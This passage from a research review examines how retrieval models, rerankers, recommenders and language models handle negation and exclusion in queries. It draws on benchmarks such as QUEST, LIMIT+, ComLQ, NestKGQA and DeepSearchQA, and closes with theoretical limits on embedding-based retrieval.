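Degenhart and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent progress on *QUEST* comes from learned associations and not from meeting the conditions. The single-condition results suggest a narrower reading, because most of the embedding models already fail when asked who likes one thing. Their low LIMIT+ scores are therefore weak evidence of how they handle "and" or "not". The same caution applies to LogiCoL. The researchers say it fell from 0.419 to 0.017 because it overfit to *QUEST*. The extra training may have done some harm, but E5-base-v2, the model LogiCoL starts from, scored only 0.032.

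LIMIT+ also suits BM25 unusually well because its queries name each like in the same words as the lists, so BM25 never has to recognise that a hooped shirt is striped. BM25's low recall on *QUEST* better indicates how it performs when queries and descriptions use different words. Results for GTE-ModernColBERT vary between studies. Degenhart and colleagues measured 0.930 on LIMIT, whereas the earlier published result was 0.548. They suggest that differences in data handling and scoring may explain such gaps.

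### Results for exclusion queries alone

For separate templates, the researchers used nDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), a measure that gives more credit to correct items near the top. If rel_i is 1 when the item in place i is correct and 0 otherwise, then:

DCG@k = Σ rel_i / log₂(i + 1), summed over places 1 to k

nDCG@k = DCG@k / (the highest DCG@k possible for that query)

A correct item scores 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. A ranking with every correct item at the top has an nDCG of 1.

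On *QUEST*'s A \ B queries, Set-Comp LSR scored an nDCG@20 of 0.19, LogiCoL 0.17 and SPLADE 0.10. On the same template in LIMIT+, Set-Comp LSR scored 0.37 and SPLADE 0.17. Subtracting the unwanted term's weights therefore roughly doubled SPLADE's score on both collections. Arithmetic on term weights worked much less well for "and" queries in LIMIT+, where Set-Comp LSR scored 0.09 with two conditions and 0.01 with three.

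The A \ B queries in LIMIT+ hardly test whether a system can find a complete set, though. They average one correct person each, and the researchers discarded any query with none, so essentially every query has a single answer. Ranking that person 20th gives a score of 1 / log₂(21) = 0.23. SPLADE averages only 0.17, so for many queries the right person was not in its first 20 results. Set-Comp LSR's average of 0.37 is about the score for ranking the right person fifth or sixth.

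The (A ∩ B) \ C queries have the opposite problem. They average 128 correct people, and recall@100 cannot exceed 0.78 for a query with that many.

### How BM25 can score well without understanding "not"

BM25 cannot handle negation, so when a query asks who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams, it raises the scores of people who like the Rams. Its recall can still be high, because recall@100 does not penalise excluded items that rank above correct ones. This explanation is an inference from how the measure works, and Degenhart and colleagues do not make it.

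Suppose 30 people like only Thin Mints, 10 like both Thin Mints and the Rams, and 25 like only the Rams. The 10 who like both match the most words, so they come first. Even if the 25 who like only the Rams come next, the 30 correct people still fill places 36 to 65:

| Places | Who is there | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | people who like both | no |
| 11 to 35 | people who like only the Rams | no |
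| 36 to 65 | people who like only Thin Mints | yes |

Recall@100 is perfect, but recall@20 is zero, and everyone in the first ten places breaks the exclusion. A user who reads only the first page would see no correct answers, while a reranker that reads all 100 results would have all of them to work with.

BM25's published average recall is 0.837 over 700 queries. Five of the seven templates, covering 500 queries, contain no exclusion. Even if BM25 had perfect recall on those 500, it must have averaged at least (700 × 0.837 − 500) / 200 ≈ 0.43 on the 200 exclusion queries. It therefore found a substantial share of the correct people for those queries, even though it could not apply the exclusions.

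The same weakness affects *QUEST*. In its A \ B queries, A has fewer than 200 members, so a retriever that found all of A and ranked its members at random would have, on average, at least half of the correct items in its first 100 results. It would beat the overall recall of every retriever in the table while ignoring the exclusion. Recall on these collections is a good measure of whether the correct items reach the next stage, but it poorly reflects whether the system understood "but not".

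### Counting the results that break an exclusion

*ComLQ* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2025; published at AAAI 2026) counts the unwanted results directly. Its collection has 2,909 queries over 11,251 Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o wrote each query from selected passages, following a set logical pattern, and three annotators checked that every query fitted its pattern.

The researchers name the 14 patterns with letters for four operations: *p* for following a relation (from a director to their films, for example), *i* for intersection, *u* for union and *n* for negation.

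| Patterns | What they ask for | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1p, 2p, 3p | a chain of one, two or three relations | 592 |
| 2i, 3i | two or three conditions at once | 474 |
| pi, ip | a relation and an intersection, in either order | 408 |
| 2u, up | alternatives, alone or followed by a relation | 451 |
| 2in, 3in, inp, pin, pni | combinations that include a negation | 984 |

"Which actor starred in a film directed by Steven Spielberg but not an American?" is a *pin* query. Answering it requires going from Spielberg to his films, then to their actors, and then removing the Americans. Such queries are rare in older tests. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the queries in existing search collections, and it classified over 93% as simple. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (Killingback and Zamani, 2025) likewise describes the standard collections as mostly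 keywords or simple questions with a single focus.

Xu and colleagues' measure, log-scaled negation consistency (LSNC), depends on v, the number of passages in the first K that break the negated condition. Their formula simplifies to:

LSNC@K = 1 − log(v + 1) / log(K + 1)

With K = 100, a list with no violations scores 1. One violation lowers the score to 0.85, nine lower it to 0.50, and a list made up entirely of violations scores 0.

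The eight retrievers scored between 0.23 and 0.38 on the five negated patterns. Under the formula, a score of 0.23 corresponds to about 34 violating passages per 100, and a score of 0.38 to about 16. These counts are not exact averages, because the researchers averaged the scores and not the counts. InteR, which uses a language model to expand the query, was among the best. Its nDCG@10 was between 0.35 and 0.40 on the negated patterns and between 0.50 and 0.72 on the other nine patterns.

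The researchers partly blame query expansion, because the expanded queries keep the word "American" and so retrieve passages that contain it. They call the results for negated queries catastrophic, which seems too strong, since InteR matched or beat BM25 on all five negated patterns by both measures.

Unlike recall, LSNC doesn't measure whether the retrieved passages contain correct answers. A hundred passages about football would score 1 on the Spielberg query because none breaks the condition. LSNC also ignores order, so a violation in first place lowers the score as much as one in hundredth place. Judging whole passages is also difficult because a passage, unlike an item in *QUEST*, can contain both a right answer and an excluded one. In the paper's example, the unwanted passage is about *Bridge of Spies* and mentions the American actor Tom Hanks, but it also names his co-star Mark Rylance,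 who is English and therefore a correct answer.

### Is finding candidates the main bottleneck?

Degenhart and colleagues also tested how well rerankers do when the retriever has missed nothing. For each query, they supplied every correct item plus ten wrong ones. Five of the wrong items were BM25's highest-ranked incorrect results, and the other five came from the bottom of its list. The scores are nDCG@5:

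| Reranker | QUEST | LIMIT+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.889 | 0.970 |
| OrLog | 0.870 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.751 | 0.858 |
| MonoT5 | 0.155 | 0.033 |

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, and the smaller Qwen model each graded every item's relevance from 0 to 4. OrLog splits the query into separate conditions, has Qwen estimate whether an item meets each one, and combines the estimates using the rules of probability. MonoT5 is the older cross-encoder discussed above, used here in its base size.

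The researchers conclude that the main bottleneck is finding the candidates, because language models can judge them well once they have them. But the test makes judging unusually easy. *QUEST* queries have about ten correct items on average, so around half of the supplied items are correct. On LIMIT+, with an average of 37 correct people, the share is nearly four in five. In a real search on *QUEST*, a recall of 0.42 means that only about four of the first 100 results are correct. Five of the ten wrong items in the test also come from the bottom of BM25's ranking, where few would be mistaken for correct ones. The other five may include items with the excluded feature, but the researchers did not select them for having it. They acknowledge that real performance would be lower.

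The comparison between the two stages is also uneven, because the retrievers had to search more than 300,000 articles while the rerankers sorted about 20. To show that judging is the easier step, the researchers would have needed to score the retrievers on the same 20 articles.

MonoT5 scored far below chance on both collections. A random order would have an expected nDCG@5 of 0.5 with ten correct and ten wrong items, and 0.27 with one correct and ten wrong. A model with no ability at all should score about as well as chance, so the explanation given by Degenhart and colleagues, that MonoT5 lacks the capacity for queries with several conditions, does not seem to account for its scores. Either MonoT5 tends to rank the wrong items that share the most words with the query above the correct ones, or the set-up was faulty. Larger versions of MonoT5 were among the better systems on NevIR and ExcluIR,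 so this result is weak evidence against cross-encoders in general.

*OrLog* (Hoveyda, Piepenbrock and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in which the system reranked the 20 items that a retriever actually returned. The retriever, E5-base-v2, found at least one correct item for 981 of *QUEST*'s 1,727 test queries, so a perfect reranker would have put a correct item first for 57% of queries. OrLog, using Llama-3.3-70B and the items' Wikipedia descriptions, did so for 31%, compared with 18% for E5's own order. OrLog's nDCG@10 was 0.197.

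OrLog falls 69 points short of a perfect score. Queries where E5 found nothing correct account for 43 of those points, and OrLog's choice among the candidates accounts for the other 26. Some of those 26 must reflect gaps in Wikipedia's categories, since a good share of the items counted as wrong in *QUEST* are right. These results support the view that retrieval is the larger problem, at least with a small retriever and only 20 candidates, but they also show a sizeable loss at the judging stage that mostly doesn't show up in the supplied-candidates test.

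It is still unclear whether a strong language model could keep excluded items out of a realistic list. Degenhart and colleagues did not give GPT-OSS-120B the first 100 results from a retriever such as GritLM-7B, which would contain few correct items and many near misses.

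## How well do models do when they write the list or the recommendation themselves?

When a chatbot writes a list from memory or builds one by browsing the web, a single model has to read the exclusion, produce the items and judge whether each qualifies. This makes it hard to tell which step caused a wrong answer.

The scores below come mostly from small models or from leading models of 2025, so they do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

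### Answers from memory

*Which bird does not have wings* (2026) introduces NestKGQA, a set of questions that each have at least one negative condition. Shim, Hwang and colleagues started from two older collections, GrailQA and GraphQ, whose answers come from Freebase, a large database of facts. Each question in those collections comes with a logical form, a version that a computer can run as a query.

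The researchers chose 3,951 questions with at least two conditions and negated one positive condition in each question's logical form, so that "produced by Boeing" might become "not produced by Boeing". GPT-4o then reworded each question to match, using ten examples written by graduate students. The students checked every result for natural wording, plausibility and correct meaning, and dropped questions that had no answer. This left 3,728 questions, of which 1,214 form the test set.

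The second condition keeps the questions sensible. As the researchers point out, "who did not write Harry Potter?" has an enormous number of answers.

They gave the test to six models without any search tool or access to Freebase. The scores are the percentage of exact matches with the stored answer:

| Model | GrailQA | NestKGQA | NestKGQA, with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 25.7 | 20.1 | 20.3 |
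| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 15.8 | 12.0 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.9 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 18.4 | 8.3 | 10.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 24.0 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek-v2-Lite | 11.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |

All six models scored lower on NestKGQA than on GrailQA. GPT-4o-mini scored more than 60% lower, and Qwen about a fifth lower. Prompting GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step raised its GrailQA score by 7 points but its NestKGQA score by only 2. The models all date from January 2025 or earlier.

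The drop reflects more than the effect of "not". Every NestKGQA question has two or more conditions, while many GrailQA questions have one, so some of the difference must come from the extra conditions. Negating a condition also changes the answer, often to a longer list. For example, most rockets are not Boeing's. A cleaner test would also give each model the original versions of the same questions.

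The correct answers also come only from Freebase. A negative condition counts as met if Freebase does not record the positive fact. This is called the closed-world assumption. One question asks how many dog breeds share the smooth fox terrier's temperament but do not come from Serbia. The stored answer is six, which depends on the temperaments Freebase lists for each breed. GPT-4o-mini answered that there were at least five and got the question wrong, although none of the five breeds it named was Serbian.

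A clearer failure in the same paper involves a question that asks for a unit of time outside the International System of Units and shorter than 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. The stored answer is Planck time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini both answered with the femtosecond, which fails both conditions because it belongs to the system and equals 10⁻¹⁵ seconds. GPT-3.5's step-by-step reasoning addressed the exclusion but wrongly concluded that the femtosecond lies outside the system because the system's unit of time is the second.

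NestKGQA is good evidence that small models answer questions containing negation badly from memory, but weaker evidence that the negation causes the errors. The paper's system, CUCKOO, relies less on memory because it turns each question into a database query.

### Lists compiled by browsing

A model that can browse does not have to remember every item, but it has to decide when its list is complete. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 900 questions from 17 fields. Most of the questions take several searches to answer, and they specify a date or a source so that the answers stay fixed. Three reviewers researched each question without seeing the proposed answer. Gupta and colleagues settled any disagreement, or dropped the question if it was ambiguous.

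The scoring combines F1, the measure used for *QUEST* above, with four categories. Suppose that the correct answer is a list of four cities:

| Answer given | Precision | Recall | F1 | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the four cities | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | fully correct |
| three of the four | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | partially correct |
| the four and one wrong city | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | correct with extraneous answers |
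| four wrong cities | 0 | 0 | 0 | fully incorrect |

One wrong extra city keeps an answer from being fully correct, even though its F1 stays high. This strict category makes sense for readers who need to rely on the list, because they can't tell which of five cities is wrong without checking them all. A model makes this kind of error when it finds every candidate but overlooks a "without" condition.

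These are the published scores for six of the ten systems, in percent, as of January 2026. The last column, calculated from the others, shows what percentage of the answers with every correct item also included a wrong one.

| System | Fully correct | Correct with extraneous answers | Fully incorrect | F1 | Complete lists with a wrong extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1 | 10.3 | 10.0 | 81.9 | 13 |
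| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2 | 8.1 | 14.1 | 79.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 59.4 | 6.6 | 19.9 | 73.2 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6 | 9.9 | 12.8 | 76.9 | 15 |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2 | 11.7 | 20.1 | 66.5 | 21 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 24.0 | 4.2 | 50.7 | 40.2 | 15 |

The best system answered about two thirds of the questions exactly right. The weaker systems gave few answers that contained all the correct items plus extra ones, but only because they seldom found all the correct items. Claude 4.5 Opus gave fewer such answers than GPT-5 Pro, but when it did find every correct item, it was more likely to add a wrong one.

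Gupta and colleagues raised the share of fully correct answers from 67% to 86% by allowing eight attempts instead of one. A user benefits only if there is some way to pick out the right attempt.

Some of the questions contain exclusions. One asks for cities that meet several conditions on housing, green space and employment, excluding those that introduced a clean air zone before 2024. Another asks which botanists with papers in an Oxford collection never held the university's Sherardian professorship. GPT-5 Pro found the right list of botanists but did not remove the professors. The researchers classify this as a failure to stop at the right point, though it looks more like a missed exclusion.

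The published results do not separate questions that ask for things lacking a feature from the rest, so they do not show how often models list items that have the excluded feature. Models also add wrong items for other reasons. The researchers' examples include listing Pluto among the planets and naming Vermont as a neighbour of Maine.

The exclusions in these examples are also unusually easy to check. The holders of a professorship form a short, complete list, and a botanist who is not on it never held the post. There is no such list for checking which restaurants serve no nuts. A good score on DeepSearchQA would therefore not guarantee good answers when the evidence is incomplete.

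The researchers keep a public leaderboard open to newer models, which may score higher than the January results.

### Dislikes that users state and dislikes that systems infer

Users can tell a recommender what they dislike by banning a feature outright ("no automatic gearbox"), describing their taste ("I'm not keen on horror"), or pressing a "not interested" button, which leaves the system to infer the reason. Only a ban gives a clear rule for judging every item.

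Guesses about what users dislike, based on their behaviour, can be poor. In *CONREC*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the "not interested" button on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. They used product categories to approximate what each user disliked most. Only 7% of the next items that users rejected fell into their main disliked category, and 17% fell into their top four. When they counted everything a user rejected over the next seven days, the top four categories came up 48% of the time.

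People may have stable dislikes despite the low figures. Taobao already hides items like those a user has rejected several times, so the user gets few chances to reject them again. The next rejection depends heavily on what the site happens to show.

Blocking a whole category is a crude response to such clicks. In the researchers' example, a user dislikes bulky footwear. Blocking all footwear would also hide slim shoes the user might want. If the user had explicitly asked for "shoes, nothing bulky", there would have been no need to infer the dislike from clicks.

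Even a dislike stated in plain words may have little effect if the recommender has never learned from one. In *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a film recommender around a written profile of each user. A language model writes the profile, and a separate model turns it into numbers and scores the films. The researchers changed profiles, for example from "the user enjoys horror" to "the user dislikes horror", and measured the genre's share of the top 20 recommendations.

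The edit had different effects on two versions of the recommender. In the first, which had learned only from profiles of what people liked, the edit did not consistently lower the genre's share. The second had also learned from profiles that described dislikes, based on films that users had rated two stars or lower, and in that version the share fell as intended.

A likely reason is that the first version's training profiles named only genres the user enjoyed, so any mention of horror was a reason to recommend it. Deleting all mention of a genre from a profile did reduce its share, so with that version, a user who wanted less horror would have done better to leave the word out than to write "dislikes". Even the second version only reduced a genre's share, which suits a user who wants less of the genre but not one who wants none.

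Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, propose a "dislike avoidance rate", the share of recommended items that have none of the features a user says they dislike. They report no measured rates, but they suggest that systems should separate soft constraints from hard ones. The same rate can be acceptable for a soft constraint and dangerous for a hard one. If a user asks to avoid peanuts and one in ten recommended dishes contains them, the rate is 90%, which is good enough if the user finds peanuts dull but not if they are allergic.

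### How often recommendations break them

The highest measured rates come from film recommendations. *SafeCRS* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took real film requests from Reddit and used a language model to infer which of 20 sensitivities, such as gore or drug use, each user would want to avoid. It scored the films using severity ratings from IMDb's parents' guide and data from DoesTheDogDie, a site where volunteers record potentially upsetting content. It also built a similar test for video games from official age ratings and content labels.

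They report the share of recommended items that conflict with a user's sensitivity, whereas the violation rate used above is the share of queries with at least one such item.

| System | Films in the top five that conflict | Games in the top five that conflict |
|---|---|---|
| NBCRS, an older recommender trained on Reddit film requests | 53.8% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 44.5% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o with a retrieval system (CRAG) | 40.1% | 6.6% |
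| GPT-5.2 | 35.1% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after the researchers' training | 1.2% | 1.9% |

GPT-5.2's figure means that its lists of five contained about 1.75 conflicting films on average. The share of lists with at least one conflicting film could be anywhere from 35%, if the conflicts are concentrated in as few lists as possible, to 100%, if they are spread across all of them.

The gap between films and games comes partly from the scoring. An item counts as a conflict if its risk score is at least 0.66. When a sensitivity depends on one category of the IMDb guide, a film's score is its severity in that category, from 0 to 3, divided by 3, so "Moderate" violence scores about 0.67 and counts. A game with a matching content label gets 0.6 if it is rated "Teen" and 0.8 if it is rated "Mature", so a Teen game with a label for blood never counts as a conflict, even for a user who wants to avoid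 gore. Hao and colleagues note that rates for games can also be low because a model recommends titles that are not in their catalogue. The lower rates for games are therefore poor evidence that models are more careful about them.

The researchers describe the sensitivities as implicit in the conversations, so 35% is also not the rate at which GPT-5.2 ignores explicit bans. The model may recommend gory films much less often to people who have written "no gore" than to people who have only hinted that they are squeamish.

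The labels are also imperfect. People who checked 50 test cases judged that the inferred sensitivity suited the user 93% of the time. But they found that the films kept as correct answers respected that sensitivity only 74% of the time, even though those films had passed the automatic check. The researchers describe conflicts among these films as rare, which seems inconsistent with a rate of about one in four.

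Training nearly removed the conflicts that the test could detect. Llama-3.1-8B started with conflicts in 21.8% of its top five films. The rate fell to 2.2% after training on examples that explain which films to drop before giving the final list, and to 1.2% after further training that rewarded suitable recommendations and penalised conflicts. Its recommendations were somewhat less relevant than GPT-5.2's, with a recall@10 of 0.111 compared with 0.138. Human raters checked two other models that had the same training and found conflicts in about 0.4% of their recommendations.

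### Explicit requirements for cars and headphones

*Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (Hallak, Ziser and Chechik, 2026) comes closer to testing bans. The study used 149 requests for car advice in which the user stated a requirement about the drivetrain or transmission, such as all-wheel drive or a manual gearbox. Seven models answered each request three times, and the researchers checked the main recommendation against official fuel-economy records and manufacturers' specifications.

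| Model | Meets the requirement | Conflicts with it | Unresolved or other |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80 | 0 | 367 |
| Claude Opus | 44 | 0 | 403 |
| Llama-70B | 62 | 6 | 379 |
| Llama-8B | 36 | 5 | 406 |
| Mistral-14B | 18 | 17 | 412 |

At least 17 of Mistral-14B's 447 answers (3.8%) broke the requirement. The researchers could judge only 35 of the answers, and almost half of those broke it. They couldn't judge most answers because a model often recommends a car without naming the exact version, and one version may have all-wheel drive while another does not.

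The zeros for GPT-5 and Claude Opus are encouraging, but they don't prove that these models never make the mistake. Even if GPT-5's 80 settled answers were an independent random sample with no conflicts, its true conflict rate could still be as high as about 4%.

A smaller check, using 44 headphone requests with a requirement about connection type, had much better coverage. Of the seven models' 924 answers, 795 met the requirement, 129 could not be settled and none was confirmed to conflict with it. Headphones are an easy case because sellers nearly always state the connection type.

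Hallak and colleagues do not report exclusions separately from positive requirements. The phrasing may not matter much for gearboxes, since "manual" and "no automatic" leave nearly the same cars, but it does for many other features. For example, a user who wants a car without a touchscreen has no equally common positive term to search for.

The framework also covers the opposite error, in which a model adds a restriction the user didn't ask for. If a user asks for "an SUV or a minivan" and the model considers only SUVs, it has wrongly excluded minivans. A violation rate would not count this error, because the recommendation may still satisfy everything the user said.

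The car and film results may be compatible. The car buyers stated a requirement about a standard specification. The film sensitivities were mostly implied, and a model can have information about a film's plot but not about whether the film includes needles. Strong models may reliably follow explicit requirements about well-documented features while missing implied ones, but no single study here tested both.

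*Re2A* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that recommends items visible in a picture of a shop. The model writes down the user's needs and constraints before it chooses an item. In one example, the user does not want a light wood finish. The older systems in the comparison tend to be misled by bright, light wood furniture, while the new one picks a black metal shelving unit. With Qwen3-VL, the new system put the right item first 48% of the time on one test, compared with 39% for the best older method. Those scores cover all kinds of request, and the paper gives no separate rate for requests with negation, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from handling it.

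None of these studies covers food, so they cannot show how often a chatbot would recommend leeks with romesco, a sauce usually made with nuts, to someone who has mentioned a nut allergy.

### Why letters are hard to exclude

When someone asks a language model for "states without the letter e", a program first splits the text into *tokens*, common chunks that are often whole words, and replaces each with a number. If "Texas" is a single token, the model receives one number, which doesn't indicate that the word contains an e. To know that, the model has to have learned the spelling from other text.

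Most experiments on excluding letters use *lipograms*, texts written without a particular letter. In *Approximately Aligned Decoding*, Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues (2024) gave Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model from 2023, five writing tasks, such as describing elephants or explaining how to tie a tie. They ran each task five times, banning a different vowel each time. With ordinary generation, the banned letter appeared in all 25 outputs.

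A lipogram is a stricter test than a list because one slip makes the whole text fail. If each token has a probability p of containing the banned letter, a text of d tokens avoids it with probability (1 − p)ᵈ. At a slip rate of 1% per token, a 200-token text would avoid the letter only 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13% of the time.

An obvious fix is to prevent the model from choosing any token that contains the letter. This guarantees that the letter never appears, but it distorts the text. Melcer and colleagues explain why with a model that has two tokens, A and B, and writes AA, AB, BA and BB equally often. If AA is forbidden, the other three should each appear a third of the time. But blocking works on one token at a time:

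| Text | Ordinary probability | Ideal probability with AA banned | Probability with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| AB | 25% | 33% | 50% |
| BA | 25% | 33% | 25% |
| BB | 25% | 33% | 25% |

The model still starts with A half the time, and then has to continue with B even when the result is unnatural. In real text, the model starts words it cannot finish. For example, with the letter "a" blocked, Mistral wrote "investiging" and "computionl modeles". It also used Cyrillic letters that look like the banned one, which obeys the rule only technically.

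Going back and choosing different words works better than simply blocking the banned letter. When the letter comes up, the researchers' method returns to an earlier point, often far enough back to replace the whole phrase. Four raters gave its texts an average of 4.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.6 for simple blocking and 4.7 for ordinary generation. The method needed about four times as many runs of the model as ordinary generation.

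Balasubramanian, Gokulakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Gatsby without the 'E'*, had similar problems when they rewrote *The Great Gatsby* without its most common letter, e. They used T5, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. At first, they simply told the models to avoid the letter, and the models often deleted it from words instead of using other words.

The final version has no e because the researchers blocked every token containing the letter, so it doesn't show that the models had learned to avoid it. The researchers had the models write several versions of each paragraph and kept the one closest in meaning to the original, but some of the meaning still changed. Fitzgerald's narrator recalls advice his father once gave him, whereas in Llama 3's version the father "has always had a lot of wisdom to pass on".

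These experiments used small models that neither reasoned at length before answering nor ran code, and both abilities could make a large difference. A model that first writes a name with spaces between the letters, as in "T e x a s", usually gets a separate token for each letter and can check them one by one. A model that can run code needs only one line to check the names of all 50 US states and return the 30 that have no e.

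## Why do retrievers favour what the user excluded, and can that be corrected?

A retriever has no equivalent of that one line of code. It ranks items by how closely they resemble the query, and "shirt without stripes" resembles a description of a striped shirt.

### How naming a feature attracts it

Suppose again that an embedding has only two numbers, but now the first represents shirts and the second represents stripes. A striped shirt gets (1, 1), a plain shirt (1, 0) and a striped scarf (0, 1). If the encoder gives the word "without" little weight, a query for "a shirt without stripes" lands near (1, 1), the embedding of the striped shirt.

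Many retrievers compare embeddings by *cosine similarity*, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two embeddings:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The length of (1, 1) is √2 and the length of (1, 0) is 1. The striped shirt's similarity to the query is therefore 2 / (√2 × √2) = 1.00, and the plain shirt's is 1 / √2 ≈ 0.71. The striped scarf also gets 0.71, so it ties with the plain shirt, the only item the shopper wants.

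A system that knows which words express the exclusion can correct the order. It embeds "stripes" separately, as (0, 1), and subtracts a multiple of each item's similarity to it:

score = cos(item, query) − β × cos(item, "stripes")

| Item | Embedding | Similarity to query | Similarity to "stripes" | Score at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped shirt | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Plain shirt | (1, 0) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
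| Striped scarf | (0, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The plain shirt overtakes the striped one when 1.00 − 0.71β falls below 0.71, which happens once β exceeds 0.41.

Real retrievers show the same fault. Shen and colleagues compared "films set in Libya and Tunisia" with "films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia", two queries with no correct answers in common. After ordinary training, a retriever's document scores for the two queries had a correlation of 0.88. The researchers think such retrievers treat every connective as "or". *SetBERT* cites earlier findings that BERT treats "and" and "not" almost as synonyms.

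Removing the exclusion from the query gives more direct evidence. In *E-SENS*, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite each ExcluIR query without naming the unwanted thing. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the share of queries with the excluded document in the top five fell from 88% to 30%, while recall@5 fell only from 94% to 93%. The other three embedding models improved by similar amounts. Naming the excluded thing therefore caused most of these unwanted results. Some of the rest are expected, because each ExcluIR query concerns two related articles.

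Image search has the same problem. *Negation Matters* (Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar, 2026) gives the example of a search for "an image of a dog not on a beach". The top five results from CLIP, a widely used model that embeds text and images in the same form, were all beach pictures.

### Models that match word by word

Late-interaction models such as ColBERT keep a separate embedding for each token, so they might seem better able to take account of "without". They compare each query token with every token in the document, keep the highest similarity, and add up the results. This is the *MaxSim* score:

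score(query, document) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

Here qᵢ is the embedding of the query's i-th token and dⱼ that of the document's j-th token. With invented similarities and one token per word, two listings might score as follows:

| Query word | Best match in "striped cotton shirt" | Best match in "plain cotton shirt" |
|---|---|---|
| shirt | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| without | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| stripes | 0.9 | 0.3 |
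| Total | 2.1 | 1.5 |

In a search for a shirt without stripes, the word "stripes" raises the striped shirt's score, and "without" does not cancel the increase. *ExcluIR* shows this with a query that excludes the band the Decemberists. The token "exclude" had low similarity to every token in the excluded document, while "decemberists" appeared in both the query and the document and added a very high score. In the NevIR study, Weller and colleagues found that ColBERT also ignores negation words in the documents.

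Training the model to reverse the query's embedding for "stripes", so that it pointed away from stripes, would not solve this, because MaxSim keeps only the highest similarity. The word "striped" would then have a similarity of about −0.9, but "cotton" might have a similarity near 0, and MaxSim would keep the 0, so the striped shirt would lose its advantage but receive no penalty.

*Quantifying and Expanding the Theoretical Capacity of Late-Interaction Retrieval Models* (2026) proves a general version of this limit. Standard MaxSim can reproduce any dot product between lists of non-negative numbers, but not every dot product that involves negative ones. The paper proposes Signed MaxSim, which gives each query token a weight that can be negative, so a good match can lower the score. The model still has to learn which tokens should have negative weights. On synthetic data, Signed MaxSim raised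 nDCG@10 from 0.008 to 0.788 for queries made up only of negations. In the paper's online discussion, one of its authors reports that early experiments on ordinary search showed little difference between standard and Signed MaxSim.

### How many sets of results can an embedding produce?

The number of values in an embedding also limits which sets of results a retriever can return. Suppose each embedding is a vector of two numbers with length 1, so that all texts lie on a circle. Four documents, A, B, C and D, lie around the circle in that order. The two documents most similar to a query are the two closest to it on the circle, and these are always neighbours. The retriever can therefore return A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A, but never A and C or B and D. With three numbers, the texts lie on a sphere, and if the four documents are spread evenly over it, the retriever can return any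 of the six pairs.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general theorem of this kind. It is the paper that introduced LIMIT, the collection of invented people and their likes. Suppose a collection has n documents and, for every possible set of k documents, some query scores each document in the set at least 2γ higher than any document outside it. Let d be the number of values in each embedding, and let C(n, k) be the number of different sets of k documents. Then:

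C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

The proof compares two queries that return different sets of documents. Document i is only in the first set, and document j is only in the second. The first query scores i above j by at least 2γ, and the second scores j above i by at least 2γ, so the two query embeddings must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the query embeddings therefore don't overlap. Because every query embedding has length 1, all the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume in d dimensions grows with the d-th power of the radius, so the larger ball can hold at most ((1 + γ)/γ)ᵈ of the smaller ones. Each set of results has its own ball, which means the same limit applies to the number of sets.

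With γ = 0.1, an embedding needs at least this many numbers:

| Documents in the collection | Top 2 | Top 10 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The researchers say embeddings for web-scale search usually contain fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest used in research contain about 4,096. Some requirements in the last column already exceed that.

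Embeddings need more numbers than the theorem's minimum. The researchers also left out language and adjusted the numbers in each embedding directly until every pair of documents was the top two results for some query. For 100 documents, this took more than 18 numbers per embedding, whereas the theorem requires only 4. By fitting a curve to such results and extending it, they estimated that embeddings of 1,024 numbers can produce every pair from about 4 million documents, and embeddings of 4,096 numbers every pair from about 250 million. These estimates are uncertain because they go far beyond the sizes the researchers tried.

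### What the theorem leaves open

In the two-number example, a query embedding of (1, −1) would rank the items correctly without any extra numbers, giving the plain shirt a dot product of 1, the striped shirt 0 and the striped scarf −1. The ranking fails because the encoder puts the query at (1, 1) instead. The theorem therefore does not show that embeddings cannot handle exclusions.

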